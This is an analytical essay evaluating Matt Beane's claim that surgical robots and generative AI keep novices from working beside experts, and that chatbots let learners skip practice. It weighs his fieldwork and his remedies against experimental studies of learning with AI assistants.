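# Matt Beane's argument that generative AI endangers the formation of human expertise

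## Beane's idea of skill and the surgical study behind it

Matt Beane, a professor of technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studies how people learn to work with robots and artificial intelligence. He argues that for most of history people became good at difficult work by helping an expert, and that employers now use intelligent machines in ways that remove the need for that help. Experts get more done this way, but because novices get less practice, the profession has fewer people some years later who can do its hard parts. Beane first made this argument about surgical robots and has since extended it to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. He adds that a learner who can get a finished answer from a chatbot may never do the work that would have taught the skill.

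Beane does field research: he goes to workplaces, watches, and asks questions. His 2017 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Operating in the shadows*, compared robotic with traditional surgery. Part of that research became *Shadow Learning* (2018), a paper that the management journal Administrative Science Quarterly printed in March 2019. That month the student newspaper Daily Nexus (2019) reported on his recent TED talk, which extended the argument beyond surgery. His essay for managers, *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), made the wider case in more detail. His book, *The Skill Code* (2024), came out in June 2024.

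By April 2024, Beane's argument also covered chatbots. Masuda (2024), in *How to build and protect skills in our modern workplace*, a university profile dated April 30, listed ChatGPT with surgical robots among the machines whose use weakens the tie between novice and expert. On the podcast How to Be Awesome at Your Job, Beane described his online essay "Don't Let AI Dumb You Down", which tells readers how to change ChatGPT's settings so that it nudges them to practice. *GenAI Is Coming for Remote Workers First* (2024) appeared in July 2024, and he later presented *Precision Proactivity* (2026), on the mental load of people who work with AI assistants. Korte (2026), in *The cost of moving fast*, reported that Beane also runs a company, SkillBench, which aims to help firms measure whether their use of AI builds or erodes their employees' abilities. He therefore has a commercial interest in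 the problem being large, though his surgical research predates the company by years.

### What he means by skill

Beane uses "skill" more narrowly than most people do. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he defined it as the ability to produce results reliably under pressure. By this definition, a trainee surgeon who knows the anatomy, has passed her exams and does well on a simulator still lacks the skill until she can reliably perform the operation on a patient, even when something goes wrong.

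In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane says that courses and books supply only "table stakes", the minimum a person needs to get started, and that the rest comes from working beside someone who knows more. The novice watches for a while, takes on the easy and safe parts, moves to riskier ones under guidance, and eventually guides others. Surgeons call this "see one, do one, teach one".

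Beane's evidence is too weak to support his confidence that people learn job skills far better through work than through coursework. He cites a 2011 survey by the consultancy Accenture, in which only one worker in five had learned any new job skill through formal training in the previous five years. In the book he adds a more rigorous survey by Paul Osterman of MIT, in which only half of American workers had received any training at all. These figures show that formal training is scarce, but not that it fails when people get it. Workers who never took a course could hardly say they had learned a skill from one. It is much easier to accept the narrower claim that practice under real conditions adds something study alone does not, and the surgical argument depends only on that claim.

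Beane names three conditions under which work builds skill: challenge, complexity and connection. Together they make up what he calls the skill code.

Challenge means working close to, but not at or beyond, the limit of one's ability. A resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training) who can already open and close a patient might attempt a few minutes of the most delicate dissection while a senior surgeon guides her. She is slower than he would be, and uncomfortable. His presence protects the patient and helps the resident see a clumsy first attempt as progress.

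Complexity means understanding the system of work around one's own task. MIT Sloan's *The War Between Technological Productivity and Human Skill* gives the example of a production-line worker who looks up from her station and watches colleagues twenty feet away pack and ship a part for an electric vehicle. When the line breaks down, she will probably have a useful idea for fixing it, and her next job may be leading the line.

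Beane uses "connection" to mean bonds of trust and respect between people. These bonds matter partly because people try harder for someone whose respect they want, and partly because experts give difficult work to novices they trust. An attending surgeon, the senior doctor in charge of an operation, gives the next turn to the resident who has earned his confidence. Beane told McKinsey that this process can also run in reverse. A novice who never gets a turn cannot ask the informed questions that would show she is learning. She comes to her next chance badly prepared, and the expert trusts her less than before.

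Beane drew these conditions from cases rather than from a theory of learning. He looked for people who had built advanced skill quickly despite new technology that stood in the way, in more than 30 occupations by his count, and asked what they were all fighting to protect in their work. This method is good for finding conditions that might matter, but it is weak evidence that they do, because the people who failed may have had some of them too. The role of connection is the hardest to establish. Surgeons presumably trust residents who already operate well, so trust may result from skill as much as produce it, and Beane's own account of the downward spiral implies that it does both.

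### The operating-room study

The research began in 2013. Beane describes the method most fully in *Today’s Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators* (2022), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Over two years he observed 94 operations at five hospitals, 478 hours in all. He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 more leading American teaching hospitals, along with residents whom those surgeons rated as either high-performing or average. His popular accounts combine the two groups of hospitals. The 2020 essay describes him as watching surgeons at 18 hospitals, and in the TED talk, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, he says he "covered" 18. The abstract of *Shadow Learning* also separates the five hospitals from the 13.

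The robot was the da Vinci, a four-armed machine that US regulators approved in 2000. A surgeon sits at a console perhaps 15 feet from the patient and moves the arms with two hand controllers.

Beane shows what the machine changed by following a resident he calls Kristen through two prostate removals six months apart. In the open operation, she makes the eight-inch incision, clamps back the tissue and has a nurse call the attending. From then on, both surgeons' hands are mostly inside the patient, with Kristen leading and the attending guiding. He lets her do a little of the nerve-sparing dissection, which can preserve the patient's erectile function and is among the most delicate work in surgery. When the prostate is out, he leaves to do paperwork and she closes the patient, letting a junior resident place the last stitches.

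In the robotic operation, the attending attaches the machine to the patient, the two walk to their consoles, and Kristen watches. She will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure, doing safe tasks such as cutting through fat. If she makes a mistake, the attending taps a touch screen and takes back the controls in front of everyone.

Kristen is best read as an illustration, because the book excerpt sets her story in Rochester, Minnesota, in 2020, but Beane had already told it in the TED talk. He has given other figures for how little practice residents get, and they vary somewhat. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), he said residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" on the robot. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, which summarizes an interview he gave to Wired, reports that residents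 sometimes get five or ten minutes at the controls and that he estimated at most one in five at top institutions was succeeding. These are round numbers from interviews, too rough to rely on individually.

Open surgery needs four hands, so the attending had to have the resident's help, and she learned by giving it. With the robot, one person controls all four arms. The resident becomes an optional novice, someone whose help the expert no longer needs. Her time at the controls now has visible drawbacks, because she works more slowly than the attending, which keeps the patient under anesthesia longer, and she makes more mistakes. An attending who wants to teach but puts his patient first will mostly operate himself. In theory he could give her one arm to control, but Beane reports that this never happens in practice.

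A comparison with laparoscopic surgery supports this reading. Laparoscopic surgeons also work through small incisions with a camera and long instruments, yet Beane says that trainees kept much of their old role. Residents were probably pushed aside because one person could now do the whole job, rather than because of small incisions or new equipment as such.

Hospitals also added robotic technique to a curriculum that was already full, and some residents mastered neither the old method nor the new one. Simulators could have made up part of the lost practice, but when Beane last checked, about a year before the 2022 article, most hospitals required only about four hours on them a year.

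### The residents who learned anyway

A minority became good at robotic surgery, and Beane wanted to know how. He calls what they did shadow learning: building skill by unapproved or rule-bending means once the approved path has stopped working. Beth, another resident in his account, trained at the same hospital as Kristen, under the same attending and with the same formal instruction. According to Beane, in *AI is No Match for This Ancient Skill-Building Strategy*, the attending let Beth operate between ten and fifty times as long. (In a four-hour case the upper figure is possible only if Kristen got less than five minutes.)

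*Shadow Learning* describes three practices among the successful residents, one of which was premature specialization. These residents sought out robotic research projects and mentors in medical school or even earlier, and neglected other subjects or their personal lives as a result. Their narrower training could become a problem in an emergency. If a surgeon nicks a vein during a robotic operation, the team may have to detach the robot quickly and open the patient by hand, which requires the general training that an early specialist has skimped on.

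Successful residents also rehearsed away from the patient, on simulators and with recordings. One told Beane that he had watched a single hour-long video perhaps 200 times. Senior surgeons looked down on this, since residents were supposed to learn in the operating room, and one remarked that watching movies does not make you an actor. Beane made the same point himself in 2020, but in a 2024 profile on UC Santa Barbara's site he presents it as the mentors' mistake, because his data showed that certain ways of reviewing video helped a great deal. The two positions are compatible if video prepares a resident to make better use of scarce time at the console. Video is still limited, because public recordings tend to show operations in which nothing goes wrong, and a surgeon has to learn how to recover from errors.

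Beane calls the remaining practice undersupervised struggle. Some residents worked under star surgeons who were officially in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others rotated from elite programs into departments with less robotic experience, where the attendings were more inclined to let them operate and less able to spot their errors. The residents told Beane they were often tense and nervous. They were also operating near the limit of their ability on real patients, often in violation of hospital policy.

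That is the clearest reason Beane does not offer shadow learners as a model to copy. He also says that shadow learning left the profession with a few hyperspecialized surgeons and too few experts to meet demand. In the TED talk he adds that nobody should have to risk being fired to learn their job. This last point seems at odds with the abstract of his own paper, where he describes the practices as "neither punished nor forbidden". Hospitals seem to have tolerated them because the results were good. Beane wants to keep the combination the shadow learners found, of real struggle and an expert close enough to prevent a disaster, and he wants employers to provide it openly.

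### How far the study reaches

Long observation is well suited to showing how participation changed and why. Beane could compare the two kinds of surgery within the same profession, see who held the instruments, and hear surgeons explain why they kept the controls. The interviews at 13 further hospitals make it unlikely that the pattern he found was peculiar to one department. They included average residents as well as strong ones, so the account of shadow learning does not rest only on successful residents.

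The study is weaker evidence of how much skill the residents lacked. In the interviews, senior surgeons' opinions determined who counted as high-performing. Beane acknowledges in the 2022 article that a review of 50 randomized trials found robotic surgery's results comparable to those of other methods, which he calls "something of a miracle" given how little practice residents get. He suggests that experienced surgeons may be offsetting the poor results of new ones, or that new surgeons may be learning on their first patients. Either could be true, but the residents' skill deficit may also be smaller than he believes.

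The hospitals Beane studied were all leading institutions. He found that middle-tier hospitals put less pressure on surgeons to finish quickly and were more willing to give a trainee control, so he may have seen the exclusion of trainees at its worst. The fieldwork is also more than ten years old. A surgeon told the American College of Surgeons (2023) that most general surgery trainees now receive training in robotics. Beane could fairly reply that Kristen also had formal training but lacked time at the controls.

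A study of surgeons also cannot show how large the effect is in other occupations. To find out whether the pattern was general, Beane approached other field researchers who had studied intelligent technology at work and looked for common patterns in their data. These cases can show that novices lose their role in quite different kinds of work, but they were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate the share of occupations in which this happens or the average amount of practice lost.

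### Losing a skill and never acquiring one

Beane's argument is mainly about people like Kristen, who never acquired skill in robotic surgery. Writers on AI and work often call everything he describes "de-skilling," and he sometimes does too. But the word fits people who lose a skill they once had, such as a surgeon who operated well by hand, spent ten years at a console and can no longer open a patient safely.

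Beane's wording does not always distinguish the two. In MIT Sloan's article, he warns that people who rely on AI will become "incrementally de-skilled", which is a claim about losing skill. Speaking to Korte, he described companies that worry about "de-skilling junior people" and also about keeping any flow of junior talent at all, and the second worry is about hiring. Labor researchers also call a job deskilled when it comes to require less ability from the person who holds it. A talk announcement from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes Beane's theory of how workers in such jobs can still build skill and move up.

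The difference determines what evidence is needed. To detect de-skilling, a researcher can test the same people before and after they adopt a tool. That test would miss Kristen's problem. To find it, a researcher would have to compare people who trained with the tool against people who trained without it, once both groups have to work alone. Beane's main claim is about residents, so it would not be refuted if experienced surgeons kept all their abilities after years on the robot, or proved if those abilities faded. In the meantime, the experts' results may look excellent. Beane said on How to Be Awesome at Your Job that the problem "shows up with a lag", when the novices turn out not to be ready for duty.

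## How AI lets experts work without novices

Kristen lost her part in the operation when one surgeon became able to control all four of the robot's arms. Beane argues that generative AI is putting junior programmers, analysts and lawyers in the same position. His argument runs in five steps:

1. An intelligent tool lets an expert do more of the job alone.
2. A novice is slower than the expert and makes more mistakes.
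3. The expert decides whether to involve the novice, and the employer judges the expert on output.
4. Novices therefore take part in less of the work.
5. Taking part beside an expert is the main source of skill, so fewer novices become experts.

Beane is talking mostly about people who already have jobs. In the podcast interview *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development* (2025), he says that companies will keep hiring some junior people, but that they aren't guaranteed to learn anything, because their seniors can manage without them.

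### Why an expert would leave the novice out

Beane told Korte in July 2026 that a senior developer can now do two weeks of work in two hours without needing to contact a junior colleague. That speed is presumably not typical, but there is little doubt that AI tools let experts in software do more alone.

Some of his other cases fit less well, because the organizations still needed novices, but only for clerical work. Callen Anthony of New York University studied an investment bank where senior partners had begun to interpret algorithm-assisted company valuations without their junior analysts. In Beane's account, the analysts still pulled raw financial reports and passed them up. He also describes police recruits who fill out the paperwork that feeds a crime-prediction system while their mentors are out in the community. This problem differs from Kristen's and is probably easier to fix, because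 a bank can seat the analysts it already employs beside the partners, while a hospital has to find a reason to let Kristen operate at all.

Generative AI also complicates the claim that novices are slow. The surgical robot did not speed Kristen up, but a chatbot can make a junior programmer very fast. The junior still lacks judgment. Gene Kim, who hosted a talk by Beane in October 2024, described a trial of a coding assistant with about 50 people, according to IT Revolution's *Expert Discussion with Dr. Matt Beane (Author of The Skill Code)* (2024). Junior developers wrote far more code than before, but senior reviewers found that it was not fit for production. In TD Magazine's *Separation Anxiety* (2025), Beane cites the software engineer Steve Yegge, who had noticed novices submitting "terrible code that worked". Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, two engineering leaders at Microsoft,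 similarly say in McKinsey Quarterly that coding assistants give senior engineers an "AI boost" but impose an "AI drag" on beginners who cannot yet steer or check the output.

These are practitioners' impressions, and not all practitioners share them. In *The role of junior developers in the world of LLMs*, a software employer writes that he hired a junior developer, a mid-level developer and an intern in one month. He says that AI changed which tasks he could give them, but that hiring beginners made as much economic sense as before.

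Beane asks when an expert should bring in someone who will be slower and make more mistakes, and answers "never". He accepts that many experts enjoy teaching. But in the talk that IT Revolution summarizes, he argues that experts have spent their working lives acquiring a taste for hard problems, and that when a tool lets them work on more of those problems, they use it every time, even if they lose the company of novices.

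Beane's "every time" is too strong even for the cases he relies on. One group at Anthony's bank ignored the new division of labor and kept its analysts working alongside the partners. The partners put up with slower work and with mistakes by the analysts that were hard to catch. The analysts learned to manage a whole valuation and found that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes valued the same company billions of dollars apart. In surgery, Beth's attending gave her many times as long at the controls as he gave Kristen, with the same robot and the same patients to protect.

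Beane made a weaker claim in the same talk, and it still holds. Novices used to be included because experts needed their help, but now their inclusion depends on the willpower of whoever controls the work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes the older arrangement in economic terms. Junior staff paid for their training by doing routine work that was valuable to the firm. If AI does that work instead, someone has to decide to pay for the training, and an expert with a deadline is unlikely to do so.

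### Evidence that novices take part less

Beane's evidence is much better for some occupations than for others. He watched surgeons himself, but for banking he relies on Anthony, who studied one firm. The records are unusually detailed, though. He says he and Anthony have transcripts of who said what every few seconds, covering thousands of hours in the two fields.

In 2025 Beane and five doctoral students interviewed people at more than 80 organizations, for about an hour each, about how they used generative AI to develop software. He called the sample globally representative. That July he hoped to post a working paper as soon as he could and submit the results to a journal in the fall, but no paper seems to have appeared. *Human Vibes* (2025), which Beane wrote with Yegge and two others, is a career guide for developers, and its publisher does not present it as the results of the interviews.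 Until a paper comes out, nobody else can check how many of the organizations had cut their juniors out of the work, or how the interviewers determined this.

Beane extends his argument to law mostly by analogy. In the June 2024 adaptation of his book, he reasons that when firms automate document review, junior lawyers no longer see what senior lawyers do all day. He supports this with a Law.com article warning that a generation of lawyers is missing out on training. The reasoning is plausible, but he cites no one who watched lawyers work before and after the change. In the same piece he claims "top-quality data on this problem from all sectors of the global economy" and lists occupations from long-haul trucking to music composition. The list shows where he thinks the pattern occurs, but not how much practice a trucker or a composer has lost.

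For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026: six senior software engineers with at least six years in the industry, and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers. The seniors said that AI let them handle work they would once have passed to a beginner. One, a startup founder, had let many of his junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and saw no effect on productivity. He could think of nothing a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing about 100,000 won (well under $100) a month.

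The same founder asked who would become the next senior, and called it a serious problem that nobody had solved. This is good support for Beane's view of how experts choose, because the founder saw the long-term harm clearly and still took the short-term gain. But a senior engineer at a large company said that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that formal training programs protect juniors at large firms, while startups assign tasks purely for efficiency. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on one exception among six interviews, but it fits what Anthony found at the bank, where the outcome also depended on how a particular group organized its work.

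The sample is small, and Yu and Moon recruited it from their own contacts. Since none of the younger participants had begun their careers, the account of what juniors lose at work comes almost entirely from seniors. It is still useful as independent evidence because people outside Beane's circle describe the same mechanism in their own words.

The seniors' memories of their own training also bear on whether skill comes mainly from working beside an expert. The founder started as a part-time developer, writing code as told and debugging it every day. The engineer at the large company did minor tasks without complaint, looked up tutorials on his own, and gradually earned harder assignments from a senior who came to trust him. His story is close to Beane's account of connection. But both men also learned a great deal from dull work they did mostly alone, so a company that kept the contact with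 experts but automated all the dull work might still lose something important.

In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied Google Summer of Code, a program that cannot run without novices. Since 2005, Google has used it to place newcomers with mentors in open source software projects, and the newcomers receive a stipend. The researchers, three of whom work at Google, screened the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and found 15 relevant threads with 194 replies. In June and July 2026 they interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

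Mentoring here was in trouble because the newcomers were using AI, even though experts' self-sufficiency should not have threatened it. Mentors had always judged a newcomer's understanding by the work submitted, and they no longer could. One mentor accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal who turned out not to know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. Mentors spent more of their time checking code and enforcing rules about AI, which left less for teaching. One organization withdrew from the program because it could not keep up.

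Some mentors found AI helpful for answering questions quickly and keeping track of projects. Xing and colleagues interviewed no newcomers, so they report only what mentors believed about newcomers' learning. Even so, the study shows that the same loss can happen in a way Beane's five steps leave out. A novice can take full part in the work without the expert finding out what the novice needs to learn next. Guaranteeing juniors a place is therefore not enough if their seniors spend the time inspecting work.

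### Why the bomb-disposal robot helped trainees

Bomb disposal is the hard case for Beane's argument, because a robot brought novice and expert together. *How can we preserve human ability in the age of machines?*, an excerpt from his book, describes a specialist called Ernie. Before the robots came, Ernie walked up to the bomb in a 75-pound protective suit while his trainee sat in a bombproof truck a hundred meters away. Protocol required Ernie to say little over the headset, and the trainee saw almost nothing of what he did. In 2002 the US military began using the PackBot, a 40-pound robot with tracks and one arm. Now both men sit in the truck. The trainee, Deshaun, drives the robot with a controller similar to a PlayStation's, and Ernie asks him questions as he works.

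Beane concludes that how the technology was used mattered more than how it was designed. Ernie could have kept the controller and left Deshaun to watch, as Kristen did. In the book, Beane writes that "someone, somewhere, decided" to give the trainee control, but in the October 2024 talk he said the arrangement arose by accident and nobody had designed it. Both accounts can be true if whoever handed over the controller was not thinking about training. But that would make bomb disposal a weaker model for employers, who are supposed to create such arrangements on purpose.

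Another possible explanation is the nature of the work. Open surgery needed two people, but with the robot one surgeon can operate alone. In bomb disposal, the robot let two people usefully share a job that one person used to do at the bomb. While Deshaun drives, Ernie can watch the surroundings and think about tactics, so he gains something by giving up the controls. An attending surgeon gains much less by giving up the console.

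The robot also removed the danger that had kept the trainee away from the bomb. A clumsy move by Deshaun may now wreck a machine, where once it would have killed someone standing over the device, but a clumsy move by Kristen still injures a patient. If these differences explain the outcome, changing who holds the controls will be harder in most workplaces than Beane implies, because the expert also needs something worthwhile to do while the novice works. He does not compare technicians who trained before the robot with those who trained after it, so the size of the benefit is also unknown.

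### Remedies at work

Beane's remedies either make the novice useful to the expert again or get someone to pay for the extra time the novice takes. In one, which he calls inverted apprenticeship, a junior person teaches a senior one a new technology and in exchange gets closer to the senior's difficult work. He thinks this is already happening in software, where companies want juniors who arrive fluent in AI.

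In *Inverted Apprenticeship*, Beane and Anthony (2024) compared their field studies of urological surgery and investment banking. Senior people had to learn new technology without looking like beginners, because their position implied they were already experts. They did this by rearranging their work with juniors in four ways, which Beane and Anthony call seeking, stalling, leveraging and confronting. All four protected or improved the seniors' standing, but the practical expertise the seniors gained varied widely, and most of the four made it harder for the most junior people involved to learn.

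In the podcast interview, Beane says that juniors in the exploitative versions "have to pay double", presumably because they give lessons and still have to work to get their own. He also says that it is uncommon for the arrangement to go well. So the study mostly documents a way for seniors to adapt that disadvantages juniors, and a company that wanted the fair version would have to insist that seniors teach juniors in return. Juniors may also soon lose their bargaining power, since a senior engineer who has learned to use a coding assistant no longer needs their lessons.

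The software interviews revealed a more surprising remedy. At some organizations, a senior engineer gives four or five juniors "impossible tasks", such as three weeks of work to finish in two hours or a day, which they can attempt only by using AI as aggressively as possible. Everyone expects the code to be bad in subtle ways. The senior then sits down with each junior, points to three or four problem areas, and may leave the junior to work out what is wrong. Beane estimates that about 80% of the code is usable and that the group becomes roughly ten times as productive. Several organizations seem to have invented the practice independently, which he takes as a sign that it is at least promising.

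He does not say how many organizations do this, and his figures are estimates from conversation. The method also seems to conflict with his own condition of challenge, since an impossible task is well beyond a junior's limit. According to MIT Sloan, he tried something similar in teaching when he had undergraduates with little or no coding experience analyze a giant dataset in Python and post their code online. They all succeeded and felt very capable, but one successful project does not yet amount to skill by his own definition.

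Any learning therefore has to come from the review, which takes the expert's time. One of the engineers in Yu and Moon's study said that AI had made code easy to generate but that it was still hard to verify. A mentor in Google Summer of Code complained of 5,000-line submissions that contributors expected back within two days. Beane's version has some advantages, because the senior sets the task and expects flaws. The mentors also found a form of review that resembles his. They asked contributors to explain why they had written something a certain way, which let them check the code and teach the contributor in the same conversation. Impossible tasks might work well in a company that protects time for such conversations, but if the company counts only the finished code, the senior has little reason to do more than fix the errors.

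Beane's most ambitious proposal is to split work much more finely before deciding what to automate. He writes in TD Magazine that managers who design work see that it requires skill but overlook that it also builds skill. He says they need to break each task into subtasks and ask what a person learns from each. In the October 2024 talk he gave an example with 97 subtasks. Perhaps 11 are worth having a senior and a junior do together, and the company can automate the rest. Perhaps three of those 11 go more slowly with a junior involved, and the company accepts the delay so that the junior can learn.

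The numbers are only an illustration, but the proposal is attractive because a manager who would never agree to slow down a whole project might agree to slow down three small parts of it. Choosing those three would be difficult. Beane told Korte that companies do not really understand the work they do and never have, so it is hard to see how they could sort 97 subtasks by what each one teaches. Some of the value may not belong to any single subtask. The Korean engineer earned his senior's trust by doing minor work well, and a company following Beane's example would probably have automated that work. Beane's own condition of complexity, the understanding of the wider system, also seems likely to suffer if juniors see only 11 pieces of it.

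More bluntly, he also suggests cutting the bonuses of managers who fail to bring experts and juniors together. His model is the teaching hospital, which accepts slightly slower operations to train residents. Cutting bonuses would at least change what employers reward. But Kristen was a resident at a teaching hospital, and despite its mission she got no more than a few minutes at the console. A bonus would have to depend on what juniors do, not just on whether they are assigned to a project.

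Steven Hunt, a psychologist who helps companies use human-resources technology, reviewed *The Skill Code* for SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. He recommends the book but says it lacks "scalable solutions" and offers relatively few specific techniques for building skill during work. Beane asks how a company could measure and reward recovery from small mistakes, and Hunt replies that psychologists have studied this extensively and already have methods that have been tested. He would have added a chapter on tools such as virtual reality for practicing dangerous tasks, software that connects novices with experts, and ways of identifying people with the potential to learn a given skill.

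Hunt has written books on these methods, so he has a stake in them too, and several of the tools he lists are closer to training than to the shared work that Beane thinks matters most. His criticism is still fair. Beane's book gives managers a ten-point checklist for each of the three conditions, which may help them notice that people have stopped learning from a job, but the checklists are much less help to a company that needs to change thousands of jobs at once.

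Beane's answer to the problem of scale is his company, SkillBench, which he founded with the computer scientist Juho Kim. It aims to give a client two figures for any use of AI, one for productivity and one for whether people are gaining or losing skill, so that managers can weigh them together. The remedy he presents as most precise is also the one his company sells, so employers have reason to ask for results before they buy. In July 2026 he told Korte that he had not yet come across a firm trying to automate the learning process itself, and that even the best leaders he met were still talking to people and running experiments by hand.

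## How chatbots let learners skip the struggle

Even if a company guarantees its juniors a place beside an expert, they may learn little, because a chatbot can do much of the work that would have taught them. Beane made this argument in "Don't Let AI Dumb You Down", an early post on his Substack newsletter. He later summarized it in *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development*, saying that default use of ChatGPT is "likely to deprive you of skill over time". Default use means using a chatbot without instructing it to make the user practice or learn. This can happen without anyone excluding the novice, so it could affect a student working at home as easily as a junior employee.

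Suppose a retailer asks a junior analyst why customers are returning more goods. She needs to combine a table of orders with a table of returns, so she asks a chatbot for finished code. The code runs, and ten minutes later she sends her manager a chart.

Without the chatbot, her first attempt might have produced far too many rows. The challenge would have been the unpleasant hour she spent finding out that some orders appear twice, a problem she would recognize next time. While looking for the cause, she might have learned that the warehouse splits large orders into two shipments and records each separately, the sort of knowledge about the wider system that Beane calls complexity. She would probably have learned it by asking a senior analyst, who would then have known that she asks good questions and might have trusted her with something harder. Beane says the loss of this connection is easy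 to miss, because the user gets a good answer, perhaps even learns something from it, and never leaves the screen.

Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they did less step-by-step debugging, read less documentation and talked through fewer problems with peers. They also felt less control over the design of their code. But they reported solving hard problems independently about as often as before, which counts against the idea that challenge disappears. Reading less documentation also doesn't prove that anyone learned less, and researchers would have to test people without the tool to find out.

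### What learners can do without the chatbot

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. They were told to finish as fast as possible, and all of them could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

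The group that had used AI did clearly worse. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, perhaps because programmers without AI had more errors to fix. In the screen recordings, the median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding the concepts that the quiz later tested. Programmers without AI had to work out what had gone wrong, which is close to what Beane means by challenge.

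Few of the participants were new to programming. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, and only four had less than four years' experience. They were beginners at one library, and they had little reason to care whether they remembered it because they received a flat fee of $150. Shen and Tamkin also did not include a group that got help from another person, so the experiment is much more relevant to challenge than to connection.

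Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied beginners in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a large Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practiced math problems with only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a plain chat interface much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

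KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, but scored 17% worse on the later test, when no one had AI. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, and did about as well as that group on the test. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

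This experiment is the best evidence for Beane's claim that default use does harm, because it randomly assigned learners to a plain chatbot or a modified one. It is less encouraging about how much a better design can add. The modified tutor version removed the harm, but even a huge improvement during practice did not lead to higher test scores.

Both experiments measured learning over hours, while Beane is worried about careers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, using records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao cites Beane's surgical study as a precedent because a chatbot can make a learner's own effort unnecessary, much as the robot made the resident's help unnecessary. Yao distinguishes between people who let AI replace their practice and those who practice with its help. Both may submit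 the same correct program, so the program doesn't show who has learned anything.

Yao could not observe who used AI, so inferred it from a pattern in users' practice: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Among users with no record of reaching two elite competitions that ban AI, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly. Each standard deviation of difference in the pattern corresponded to a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear relationship among users who had reached those competitions. Among the most recent entrants to one of them, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a larger shift toward the pattern went with slightly higher team scores, about 0.16 more problems solved against an average of 4.8.

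Contestants at the collegiate finals work under supervision without AI, so their scores measure unaided skill. Codeforces ratings measure it less reliably because they come from online contests, where nobody can stop a contestant from using AI. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI do their practicing, and this may be right. But practice habits did not change sharply when the main AI tools came out, and the difference between older and newer users was largest on the problems AI handled worst, which is odd if the pattern reflects AI use. The paper deserves much less weight than the two experiments, but it gives some reason to think that the same tool can accompany slower learning for some people and better results for others.

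### Learners who gained from AI

The evidence most troublesome for Beane's argument comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 support agents as a company gradually introduced an AI assistant that gave them suggestions. Access to the assistant raised the issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. The 2023 version of the paper reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents and almost none for experienced ones.

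Those figures describe work done with the tool, so on their own they don't contradict Beane. The Turkish students also did better while they had the chatbot. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, has the same limitation. The weaker agents again gained the most, but the paper leaves long-run learning to future research.

The customer service study has a better test, because the assistant occasionally stopped working. During these outages, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents who had been using it still outperformed agents who never had, which suggests that they had learned answers from it. They were also serving real customers, so their performance is closer to what Beane means by skill, reliable results under pressure, than a score on a math test or programming quiz.

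One likely reason is that the assistant drew on successful conversations, so its suggestions passed on what the best agents did. A new agent saw something like an expert's answer when she needed it and still had to deal with the customer herself. Kristen, the surgical resident, by contrast, could watch the expert work but had no part in it. The result probably doesn't extend to every kind of skill, though, since remembering a good reply to a common complaint is easier than working out a reply to an uncommon one.

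Chess is a similar case. Yao cites a 2023 study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gains among lower-rated players. The computer replaced the opponent, but the player still had to find the moves.

Kent Beck, who created the Extreme Programming development method, argues that juniors who use AI well learn faster. This would match many developers' experience. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI to take on work that had been beyond their reach. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents reported significant learning benefits, and the same share named skill degradation as a challenge. A developer could sincerely report both, so asking developers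 how much they have learned is a poor way to settle the question.

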